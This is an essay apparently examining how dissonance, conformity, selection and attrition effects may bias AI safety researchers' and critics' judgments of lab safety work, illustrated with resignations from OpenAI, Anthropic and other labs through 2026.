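If the same thing happens in AI safety, nonprofit researchers on modest salaries should be more biased about their work than lab researchers with millions of dollars in shares, which is the opposite of what their financial interests suggest. A lab employee who suspects that the work is useless can still justify doing it for the money, but someone who turned down the lab's offer to work for a small charity may badly need to believe that the charity is doing good.

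Applying the theory this way has problems, though. Festinger's students said something they knew was false, whereas most nonprofit researchers believe in their work, so they may feel almost no dissonance. And money may be a poor excuse for a lab researcher who took the job to prevent human extinction, because thinking "I did it for the money" might add to that person's discomfort.

The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 of the original 71. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group, including two who had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Dropping people who refuse to go along with an experiment tends to leave those whose opinions are easier to change, and dropping more of them from one group can create a difference that the payment didn't cause.

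### A replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, on the theory that having no choice is as good an excuse as being paid well. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test of this kind, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The experiment they modeled it on had ten students in each group and reported a very large effect.

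Most of the students had five minutes to write arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, an increase nearly all of them opposed. The experimenters told some of these students to write the arguments and reminded others that they were free to refuse. Another group wrote about something else. Everyone then rated the fee increase from 1 to 9, where 9 meant strong support.

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their opinions. Students with a free choice rated the fee increase 2.60 on average, those without one rated it 2.66, and those who had written about something else rated it 2.14. So writing the arguments made people a little more favourable, by about half a point, whether or not they felt responsible for them.

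The experiment didn't vary pay, so it doesn't directly contradict the result with $1 and $20. Critics also pointed out that students who had simply been told to write still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible and changed their opinions for that reason. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher perceived choice in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had still counted those studies as support for the theory. They agree that their experiment doesn't disprove cognitive dissonance, since other kinds of experiment might still support it. But many of the earlier experiments of this type had only 10 or 20 people per group, so the old results aren't strong evidence against the new one.

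The effect of writing did survive the test. Vaidis and colleagues note that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, as the debaters and mock lawyers seem to have done. They found that writing against one's own opinion made students more uncomfortable, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who had freely chosen to write, the most uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the fee increase, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to escape discomfort. Perhaps those students had hated the increase most to begin with.

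There is therefore little evidence that low pay makes nonprofit staff more biased. The claim assumes that people change their beliefs more when they lack an outside excuse, and the best experiment found no sign of that. Nonprofit staff may still talk themselves into believing what they write in grant applications, since five minutes of writing shifted the views of students who started out firmly opposed.

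### Belonging to a side

Someone who trains models to recommend shoes can admit that the work is useless and still think of themselves as a good person. Many safety researchers can't separate their work from their view of themselves so easily. They tell their parents and friends that they work on making AI safe, and if the work does harm, they have to stop describing themselves that way. Campaigners against the labs have a similar problem if they think of themselves as the people who gave the warning.

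The law professor Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective" reasoning for defending beliefs that mark someone as a member of a group. He points out that it can serve a person's interests very well. An ordinary voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the law, but the voter may lose friends over the wrong opinion. A safety researcher at a large lab is in a similar position. If the researcher quits, the lab will probably carry on much as before, but the researcher may lose most of their social life.

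In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented trial. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it improved and 21 got worse. So 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the cream users had the lower rate of improvement.

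Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. They answered correctly more often when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill selectively, accepting the tempting answer if they like it and working out the percentages if they don't.

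This would be worrying for AI safety, where nearly everyone is good with numbers. But other researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the study in 2021, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Their participants also favoured answers that suited their politics, but the tendency didn't grow with numerical skill the way Kahan had predicted. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

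Even the part of Kahan's result that other researchers reproduced may come from differences in people's prior beliefs rather than from loyalty, because Kahan couldn't randomly assign their politics.

Intelligence doesn't seem to make safety researchers worse at judging their own side, so it would be wrong to discount their opinions more heavily because they are clever. But there is also no good reason to think it protects them from bias.

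### What colleagues do to an opinion

People can also conform to a group they don't much care about belonging to. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was the same length as another. Each student answered after hearing several others, all secretly working for Asch, confidently pick the same wrong line. People who do this task alone almost never make a mistake, but Asch's students agreed with the group about a third of the time, though roughly a quarter of them never did. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many of these mistakes.

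Some of the participants knew that the group was wrong and went along with it anyway, so the experiment overstates how far colleagues change what people privately believe. But anyone can see the length of a line, whereas nobody can see whether a lab's safety work does more good than harm. It is therefore sensible for a new employee to give some weight to the views of people who have thought about it for longer, but those people may have formed their views in the same way.

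In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Jacob Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues at Anthropic. He said they have accepted that the race is happening and have decided to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as they can, even if they think everything may well get out of control. Coxon had left and was criticising the company, so his account may be unfair to those who stayed. If it is accurate, new employees can pick up from their colleagues the assumption that someone else would build the technology anyway, without anyone having to argue for it.

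The Anthropic employee who said his surroundings influenced him far more than his equity was thinking of Berkeley and San Francisco as well as the office. Safety researchers at rival labs and nonprofits often live in the same few cities, read the same online forums and go to the same parties. They may live with people whose work they are supposed to judge. As a result, they have much of the same information, which is useful, but they also tend to make the same mistakes.

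When people share mistakes, asking more of them doesn't help much. Statisticians have a formula for this. If n people give estimates, and the errors in any two of their estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of all their estimates is about as reliable as the average from this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation (ρ) of 0 means that one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. Suppose ρ is 0.3 among the staff of one lab, a hypothetical value but not an extreme one for people who work together every day. The judgments of thirty colleagues then give about as much information as those of three independent people. A thousand colleagues would give hardly any more, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

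Asking people whose mistakes have different causes helps much more. If 15 of the 30 came from the lab and 15 from somewhere with equally strong but unrelated influences, the group would be worth nearly six independent people. But it is hard to find 15 such people who know enough about the work. An AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley may be a few streets from the researchers it criticises, and many of its staff learned the subject from the same books.

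The labs' critics are no more independent of each other than the labs' researchers are. Thirty critics who signed the same open letter, follow the same writers and meet at the same protests may also amount to only about three independent opinions. Bengio's letter could make both groups more uniform if the researchers who agree with him leave the labs and join critics who already agree with him.

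## Who enters the field

Colleagues who make the same mistakes will tend to agree with each other. But colleagues can also agree when each judged honestly and independently, with nothing to gain, because people who reached the opposite judgment never entered the field.

### Joining and declining

Suppose many people are considering jobs in lab safety research, and each wants one only if the work does good. None of them knows the work's true value, which may be positive or negative. Each person studies the arguments and arrives at an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so people guess too high as often as too low, and about two-thirds miss by less than 1 unit. Anyone whose estimate is above zero joins.

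If the true value is 0, the half who guessed too high join, and their estimates average +0.80. If the true value is −0.5, the work does harm, and only people who overestimated its value by more than 0.5 join. They are about 31% of the total, and their estimates average +0.64.

| True value | Share who join | Average estimate of those who join | Average estimate of those who decline |
|---|---|---|---|
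| +0.5 | 69% | +1.01 | −0.64 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| −0.5 | 31% | +0.64 | −1.01 |
| −1 | 16% | +0.53 | −1.29 |

In all four cases, all the staff think the work does good, so a journalist who asks them will hear a unanimous yes whatever the truth is. The number of people who declined the job is much more informative. A journalist who knew that 69 of the 100 people who considered the job had turned it down could work out that the true value was probably near −0.5.

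Nobody knows what share of the people who consider the work go on to join, because most who decide against it stop reading about it. That share also depends on things other than the value of the work. Suppose the pay is good enough that people join whenever their estimate of the work's value is above −0.5. If the true value is −0.5, half of them join, and 38% of the staff think their work does harm. If the true value is +0.5, only 18% of the staff think so. An outsider can therefore learn something about the work's value by polling a well-paid team, at least until the doubters leave or change their minds. Unanimous belief that the work does good is weakest as evidence at an organisation that people join purely to do good, which probably describes some nonprofits better than the labs.

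Selection has a strong effect only when a project's value is hard to judge. If people's errors were a tenth as large, almost nobody would join a project worth −0.5. If their errors were twice as large, 40% would join, and those who joined would estimate its value at +1.43 on average, so the staff would be more enthusiastic about the same harmful work. People's errors about the value of lab safety work are probably large.

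Lab staff could have come to agree in this way, without motivated reasoning, but none of this proves that they did.

### Why every lab can seem the best one

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, the economist Eric Van den Steen (2004) describes a similar effect among people who choose between several courses of action. In his model, people reason correctly and have no wish to believe anything in particular, but they start from different beliefs. Each picks the action that seems most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate. The same mechanism makes people credit their successes to their own choices, blame their failures on outside events, and expect to outperform others. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen (2002) also argues that two people's estimates of their own contributions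 to a joint project will often total more than 100%.

Bengio's observation that each lab considers itself the one to trust could have the same innocent explanation. Suppose three labs are equally careful. Applicants rate how careful each one is, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and join the one they rate highest. On average, they will overrate their own lab by 0.85 and underrate each of the others by 0.42. Staff at all three labs will sincerely think theirs is considerably more careful than the others.

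The figure of 0.85 comes from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the general problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their results. The average error grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 1.54 with ten. A graduate who compares ten careers and picks the most promising should therefore expect more disappointment than one who compares two.

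Smith and Winkler assume only that each estimate is right on average before anyone chooses, and don't need Van den Steen's assumption that people start with different beliefs. A person chooses the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the option that is really best. On average, the estimate for the best option equals its true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the chosen option. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

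The error is smaller when the options really differ. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. People choose the best option 73% of the time and overrate their choice by 0.54 on average, a figure the original paper had put at 0.22. If some labs really are much more careful than others, most applicants who care about this will find the right one, though they will still overrate it somewhat.

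Errors that apply equally to every option don't add to the curse. An applicant who is too optimistic about alignment research in general will overrate all three labs by the same amount. This doesn't change which lab looks best, but it makes joining a lab look better than it should compared with staying out, and someone who compares only labs will never notice the mistake.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) that picking the option with the highest estimate may still be the best anyone can do despite the curse, but that it is a mistake to keep believing the estimate afterwards.

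### Allowing for the filter in advance

Smith and Winkler correct for this effect by treating an estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with one's prior expectation. Suppose safety jobs vary in true value, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors in estimating it are just as large. Someone who estimates a job's value at +0.8 should then believe +0.4, because on average half of a high estimate is error. The raw estimates of those who join will average +1.13. Halving these gives an average of +0.56, which is also the average true value of their jobs. So someone who allows for the effect in advance need not be biased, even though they chose the job because it looked good.

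In this example, three-quarters of those who join really do good. When jobs differ in value and people can partly see the differences, the filter steers them towards the useful ones. This supports Carlsmith's view that the details of a role matter. A researcher who has examined one job closely and turned down others has some reason to think it is better than average.

But halving an estimate never changes its sign. Suppose everyone is judging the same thing, such as whether alignment research as a whole speeds up the race too much, and the true value is −0.5. The same 31% still join, and they all still think the work does good, though their estimates are half as large. Fewer would join only if people started out expecting such work to usually do harm. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy because it isn't clear where people should get these starting expectations. Safety researchers have no list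 of past results like the hundreds of earlier drug outcomes a drug company can look up.

The people in Van den Steen's model can't use the remedy, because they start with different expectations. Each has reasoned correctly from their own expectations and sees nothing to correct. To see a need for correction, they would have to accept that other people's starting expectations might be as good as theirs.

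Even people who know about a filter often fail to allow for it. Jehiel (2017), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, describes investors who judge a new project by the results of similar ones, but can see only projects that someone backed. In his example, half of all projects succeed. Those that will succeed look either good or middling, and those that will fail look either bad or middling, though two people can have different impressions of the same project. Careful investors back only projects that look good to them, so everything they back succeeds. Half of those projects look middling to a newcomer who studies their record. Since they all succeeded, he concludes that middling projects are safe, although half of them fail.

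In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people play an investment game based on this model and found strong evidence of the newcomer's mistake. The mistake was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, because careful investors leave a more flattering record. In an earlier version of the paper, Barron and colleagues report that people made the mistake despite having full information about how the data arose.

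A student considering alignment research is in a similar position. They can read the papers and talk to people who built careers in the field, but they can't see the projects that nobody started because they looked useless or harmful. The comparison isn't exact, because Jehiel's investors eventually see whether a project paid off, while researchers see only whether a technique worked. Jehiel also explains that the mistake is hard to correct because a person would need to know how others formed their impressions and decided what to back, which the record of successes doesn't show.

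### When one optimist is enough

A researcher who joins a large lab adds a little to the work of hundreds of others, but some decisions need only one person to go ahead, such as founding a new lab or publishing a technique that also makes models more powerful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study decisions of the second kind in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that everyone wants what is best for the world, that the action has the same value whoever takes it, and that people's errors in estimating that value are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low.

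Suppose the true value of founding another lab is −1 on the scale used above. One group has a 16% chance of misjudging it as positive. If four groups consider the idea separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten groups it is 82%. The founders would be the people with the highest estimate, though they would be sincere and no worse at reasoning than anyone else.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which one person can block something that needs everyone to take part. A voluntary pause among the frontier labs would be an example if it worked only when all of them joined. The lab least in favor of pausing would then decide for all of them.

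A founder can correct for the curse without talking to the other groups. The winner of an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. In the same way, a founder can ask what the lab would be worth if every other group had looked at the idea and rejected it. If possible projects vary in value as the jobs did above, then with two groups, each should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The founder therefore needs to know roughly how many other groups could have started the same lab.

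Another remedy is a majority vote among those able to act, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this favours people who like the idea. It leaves out people who lack the skills to act only because they decided long ago that the idea was bad. A vote of alignment researchers on whether alignment research does good has this flaw, since it excludes people who rejected the field early on and never joined it.

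One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples closely resembles the race argument in AI. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he came to believe the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

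Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, because dissidents and whistleblowers have often done much good. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. Neither side has counted the cases. But even if lone action has usually turned out well, the person who acts alone is still likely to overrate the plan.

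### Sceptics who stop listening

People also drop out while they are still hearing the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell describes this in an essay quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). One of Trammell's examples is the claim that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money and talent. People hear a first round of arguments, and each seems as strong as it really is, plus or minus a random error. Those who aren't impressed lose interest. The rest raise objections, hear a second round in reply, and so on. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, but they heard the later arguments only because the earlier ones had persuaded them.

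Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and at each step 80% accept it and continue while the rest drop out. The number remaining falls to 800, 640, 512, 410 and finally 328. Those 328 people are about a third of those who started, but 80% of those who heard the last step.

Sceptics also look unreasonable when considered individually. Of the 800 people who considered the second step, 640 accepted it, so the objection of someone who stopped there seems wrong to four out of five of the people who know it best. The same is true of every other sceptic, even though sceptics outnumber believers two to one. A believer can therefore honestly report that nearly everyone who engages with the argument agrees, and that each critic makes a mistake most people can see.

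The believers could still be right. If people judge each step independently and are usually correct, then an 80% majority at every step is strong evidence that every step is true, and the sceptics are people who happened to reject a true step. That evidence is weaker if some people are generally more open to this kind of argument. Suppose half the audience accepts any step 95% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time. About 73% accept the first step. By the fifth, nearly all the people who are hard to persuade have dropped out, so 92% of those who remain accept it, even though it is no more convincing than the first.

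Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Noosphere89 posted the essay, mostly argued about how much this matters. Raemon objected that the quality of the critics' replies is also evidence. Raemon had been wary of complicated arguments for AI risk, and became more convinced over four years partly because critics seemed not to understand the main points. Raemon's point is fair, since Trammell's model treats careless and careful objections alike. But people who drop out at the first step have little reason to spend years improving their objections, so the published criticism may be worse than what they could have produced. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence, but thought the selection effect was so strong that people can learn only a little from arguments.

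Another participant, 1a3orn, added that if a movement's early arguments are weak, or its leader is rude, critics leave sooner and fewer remain to attack its later claims. Email scammers do something similar on purpose when they tell an implausible story so that only the most trusting people reply, but a movement could benefit without anyone intending it. Charlie Steiner doubted that people hear arguments in order and stop at one they dislike. Steiner suggested that they may hear some of everything and gradually lose patience, but thought the result would be much the same.

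Trammell's model also predicts that if random errors alone kept believers in the field, one more good objection would persuade about a fifth of them to leave. Committed believers usually seem harder to persuade than that, so something else must keep them there, such as good reasons, friends or years of work.

### The filters on the other side

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one. If people enter AI safety only when their estimate of the danger is at least one standard deviation above the average person's, their estimates will average about 1.5 standard deviations above it, whether they go to a lab, a university or a campaign group. When a lab researcher and a campaigner who otherwise disagree both say that AI could kill everyone, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither would be likely to work in the field without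 that belief.

Selection also affects the views of people who dismiss the danger. Many machine learning experts have never looked closely at the arguments, and some who did were alarmed and left ordinary research. Those who remain are partly the people whom the arguments didn't persuade, so their lack of worry is no more neutral than the worry of safety researchers.

Campaigns against the labs recruit from the people who declined lab jobs. If everyone with a negative estimate became a campaigner, and the true value of lab safety work were 0, lab staff would estimate its value at +0.80 on average and campaigners at −0.80. Everyone within each camp would agree on whether the work does good, and the two camps would disagree, even though nobody had reasoned badly. The gap between the averages is almost no help in judging which camp is right, because it is about 1.6 if the true value is 0 and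 about 1.65 if the true value is either +0.5 or −0.5.

Most people who turn down a lab job don't go on to campaign against the labs, since campaigning usually pays little and can lose them friends. Suppose only those with estimates below −1 campaign, while the true value is still 0. Then half of those who considered the question work at labs, 16% campaign against them, and the other 34% do something unrelated. The campaigners' estimates average −1.53, so they seem about twice as extreme as the lab staff, but only because a mild critic has less reason to campaign than a mild supporter has to take a well-paid job.

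A reporter who interviewed everyone in both camps would find 76% in favour of lab safety work, even though opinion was evenly split among all those who had considered it. The reporter would miss the 34% with mild doubts, because they now work as teachers, doctors or ordinary software engineers and nobody thinks to ask them.

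## Who leaves and who stays silent

Some people with doubts about safety work take a job in it anyway, perhaps for the pay or to see for themselves. If they later leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, the team's average opinion of its own work will rise over time without anyone changing their mind.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a general theory of organisations on this idea. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), he argued that people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, that organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and that employees leave if they turn out not to fit. Psychologists call this the attraction-selection-attrition model. Schneider expected this process to make an organisation's staff increasingly alike, and worried that people who are too alike might be slow to notice when the organisation needs to change.

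In 1998 he and three colleagues compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers at the same organisation resembled each other more than chance would explain, as the model predicts. But hiring alone could produce that result, so the study doesn't show how much departures contribute.

### What unequal departures do to a team

Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 70 think their work does good and 30 think it does harm. Each year 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters leave. After three years, 51 believers and 10 doubters remain, so 83% of the staff think their work does good. If the lab fills every vacancy with a believer, the figure is 90%.

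Even if the lab doesn't favour believers when it hires, and its new recruits are split 70 to 30 like the original team, 80% of the staff will think well of the work after three years, and the share will eventually settle at 87.5%.

These leaving rates are invented, and the gap between them is probably too wide for an ordinary employer. In 2005 Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled studies of how well employees' values matched those of their organisations. Employees who fitted better were less likely to leave, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.14. In the imaginary lab, the correlation between believing in the work and leaving in the first year is about −0.25. Rates of 13% for believers and 24% for doubters would match the studies better.

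| Believers who leave each year | Doubters who leave each year | Who fills the vacancies | Share who think the work does good after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | nobody | 83% |
| 10% | 30% | the original 70–30 mix | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | believers only | 90% |
| 13% | 24% | nobody | 78% |
| 13% | 24% | believers only | 87% |

Even the wider gap might be too small for AI safety, since believing that your work may help to kill everyone is a stronger reason to resign than disliking the company's style. But Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that fit was much more closely related to wanting to leave (a correlation of about −0.35) than to actually leaving, so evidently many people who want to leave stay.

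The people who leave aren't a fair sample either. In the version with rates of 10% and 30%, about 19 believers and 20 doubters leave over the three years. Interviews with everyone who left would show opinion almost evenly divided, and interviews with the remaining staff would show 83% in favour, although the team started at 70%. Believers who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute also have no reason to announce it. If a fifth of the departing doubters wrote about their reasons and none of the believers did, the only public accounts would come from four critics.

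Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, described a faster version of this process in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the hottest ones escape. Yudkowsky suggested that, similarly, a group's most sceptical members leave when it receives bad news, so the average member becomes more convinced just when the evidence has got worse. The enthusiasts also have fewer people to argue with them. Mild sceptics are now the group's most doubtful members, and may find it less comfortable to stay. If the doubters' leaving rate in the imaginary lab rose from 30% to 40% and then 50%, believers would make up 89% of the remaining staff after three years, compared with 83% if the rate stayed at 30%.

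Yudkowsky was trying to explain reports that some cults believe more strongly after a prophecy fails. The most famous such report is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, about a small group that expected a great flood in December 1954. According to the book, members who waited together mostly kept their faith, while those who were alone mostly lost it. But Thomas Kelly, who went through Festinger's papers, argued in 2025 that most members soon gave up the belief and that the researchers, who had secretly joined the group, had influenced what happened. Whenever sceptics leave first, evaporative cooling follows arithmetically, but this cult is poor evidence of how often they do.

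### How much the missing people could change the answer

An outsider rarely knows the leaving rates, but can still work out how wrong the remaining staff's answer could be. Suppose 100 people joined a lab's safety team in the same year and 60 are still there. Of those 60, 54 (90%) think the work does good. Nobody has asked the other 40. The share of the whole cohort who think the work does good could be anywhere from 54%, if all 40 think it does harm, to 94%, if all 40 think it does good.

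The economist Charles Manski developed this way of handling missing answers. It requires no guess about why people left, but the range is always as wide as the share of people missing. Tracing those people narrows the range. If a researcher traces 30 of the 40 missing people and learns that 12 think the work does good, then 66 of the 90 known answers are favourable, and the true share must lie between 66% and 76%.

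The calculation assumes that people answer honestly. If five of the 54 favourable employees were hiding their doubts, the bottom of the original range would fall to 49%, and the outsider could no longer be sure that most of the cohort approved of the work.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he said that August that about 30 of its staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. If his figures are right, then even if all 16 thought OpenAI's safety research did good, the share of the original 30 who thought so could have been anywhere from 53% to 100%.

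The departures from OpenAI followed a fight over who controlled the company. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and he did (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Most of the old board then left. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, another member of the team, said he had quit because he "didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*).

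Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. The departures are roughly what Schneider's model predicts, because the company had moved towards products and people who had joined for another purpose no longer fitted.

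But few of these people seem to have decided that safety research does harm. Kokotajlo thought he had "probably made a positive difference" at OpenAI, and regretted only that he hadn't left sooner. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate more on alignment. By the following February he had left Anthropic too, for a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who leaves one lab to do alignment research at another has judged the first employer, but hasn't rejected the work. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 14 departures as rejections of lab safety research, since some suggest support for it.

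OpenAI's exit agreements made it hard for departing employees to criticise the company, because anyone who refused to promise never to disparage it risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, believing at the time that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

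The threat could distort the record even though OpenAI never carried it out, because people decide whether to speak before they know whether the company will follow through. Secrecy made this worse, because until May 2024 an outsider who noticed that a former safety researcher had not criticized OpenAI would reasonably have been mildly reassured, not knowing that the researcher might have signed an agreement not to.

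Staff who stayed were also careful about speaking publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking the companies to let people raise concerns without retaliation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer reported that most employees seemed content, but a survey of those willing to be quoted would have found much the same thing whether or not most employees were content.

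This kind of silence is also common in ordinary companies that have no secret contracts. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees from several industries for a 2003 study, and 34 remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise a problem with their bosses. They most often feared that others would see them as troublemakers. The sample is small. The problems ranged from unfair pay to a colleague's incompetence, and few were as awkward to raise as the idea that one's whole team does harm.

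### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, at age 27. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

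Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might benefit from damage to Anthropic. But he said that neither company was acting responsibly, so his criticism threatened the shares he had kept as well as those he had given up. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people can be wrong about AI too.

Coxon's case against Anthropic was mostly about the future. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, but expected the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. According to Stanciuc, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. Critics said this left the public with little to check. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information"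 about either company's practices.

The criticism is fair, but Coxon's resignation is still informative. According to *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, he decided to quit after hearing Anthropic's research lead discuss the company's plans for the coming year. Some people in that conversation had stopped expecting regulation to arrive in time, and they thought international cooperation was even less likely. Coxon had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close. Outsiders can therefore understand why he changed his mind, even though they can't check what the research lead said.

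Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and published his account three days after Coxon's. He had planned to write about his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to say more. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while people outside the labs can't see what is happening inside them. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check their safety measures.

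Benton's new employer, METR, does that kind of checking, and would have less to do if the public came to trust the labs' own reports. This gives him a stake in his argument, though a much smaller one than millions of dollars in shares, and he may well have chosen METR because he already believed that outside checks matter. Still, his argument suits his new job about as well as a lab researcher's argument for staying suits a job at the lab.

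In October David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* about his resignation from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI still releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems appear, but that advanced AI needs the kind of care that nuclear power stations and airlines take. Huxiu adds that he and his colleagues were so busy with successive launches that they had little time to consider fundamental changes.

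Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), and he didn't accuse them of bad faith. He criticized the way the company works, which he had seen first-hand for years. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had some evidence for this, because in the same week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that failed OpenAI's safety tests. That case also fits Robinson's account, because he claimed only that OpenAI isn't careful enough to prevent a rare disaster, not that it ignores every warning.

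Coxon mainly objected to the race, Benton to the secrecy and Robinson to the culture. None of the three argued that safety researchers make the world worse by doing safety research. A reader could accept everything they wrote and still think a good alignment researcher should stay at a lab, or at least that someone should.

### People who leave for other reasons

People's reasons for leaving can vary. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't give a specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur noted in *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left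 OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Such farewells became common enough that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, parodied them online.

In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's summary, some feared losing control of AI, others objected to military work, and some thought they could do better research on unemployment outside a company. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research, was mainly concerned with how ordinary people would get through the transition. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded AVERI to audit AI companies because he didn't want them to assess themselves.

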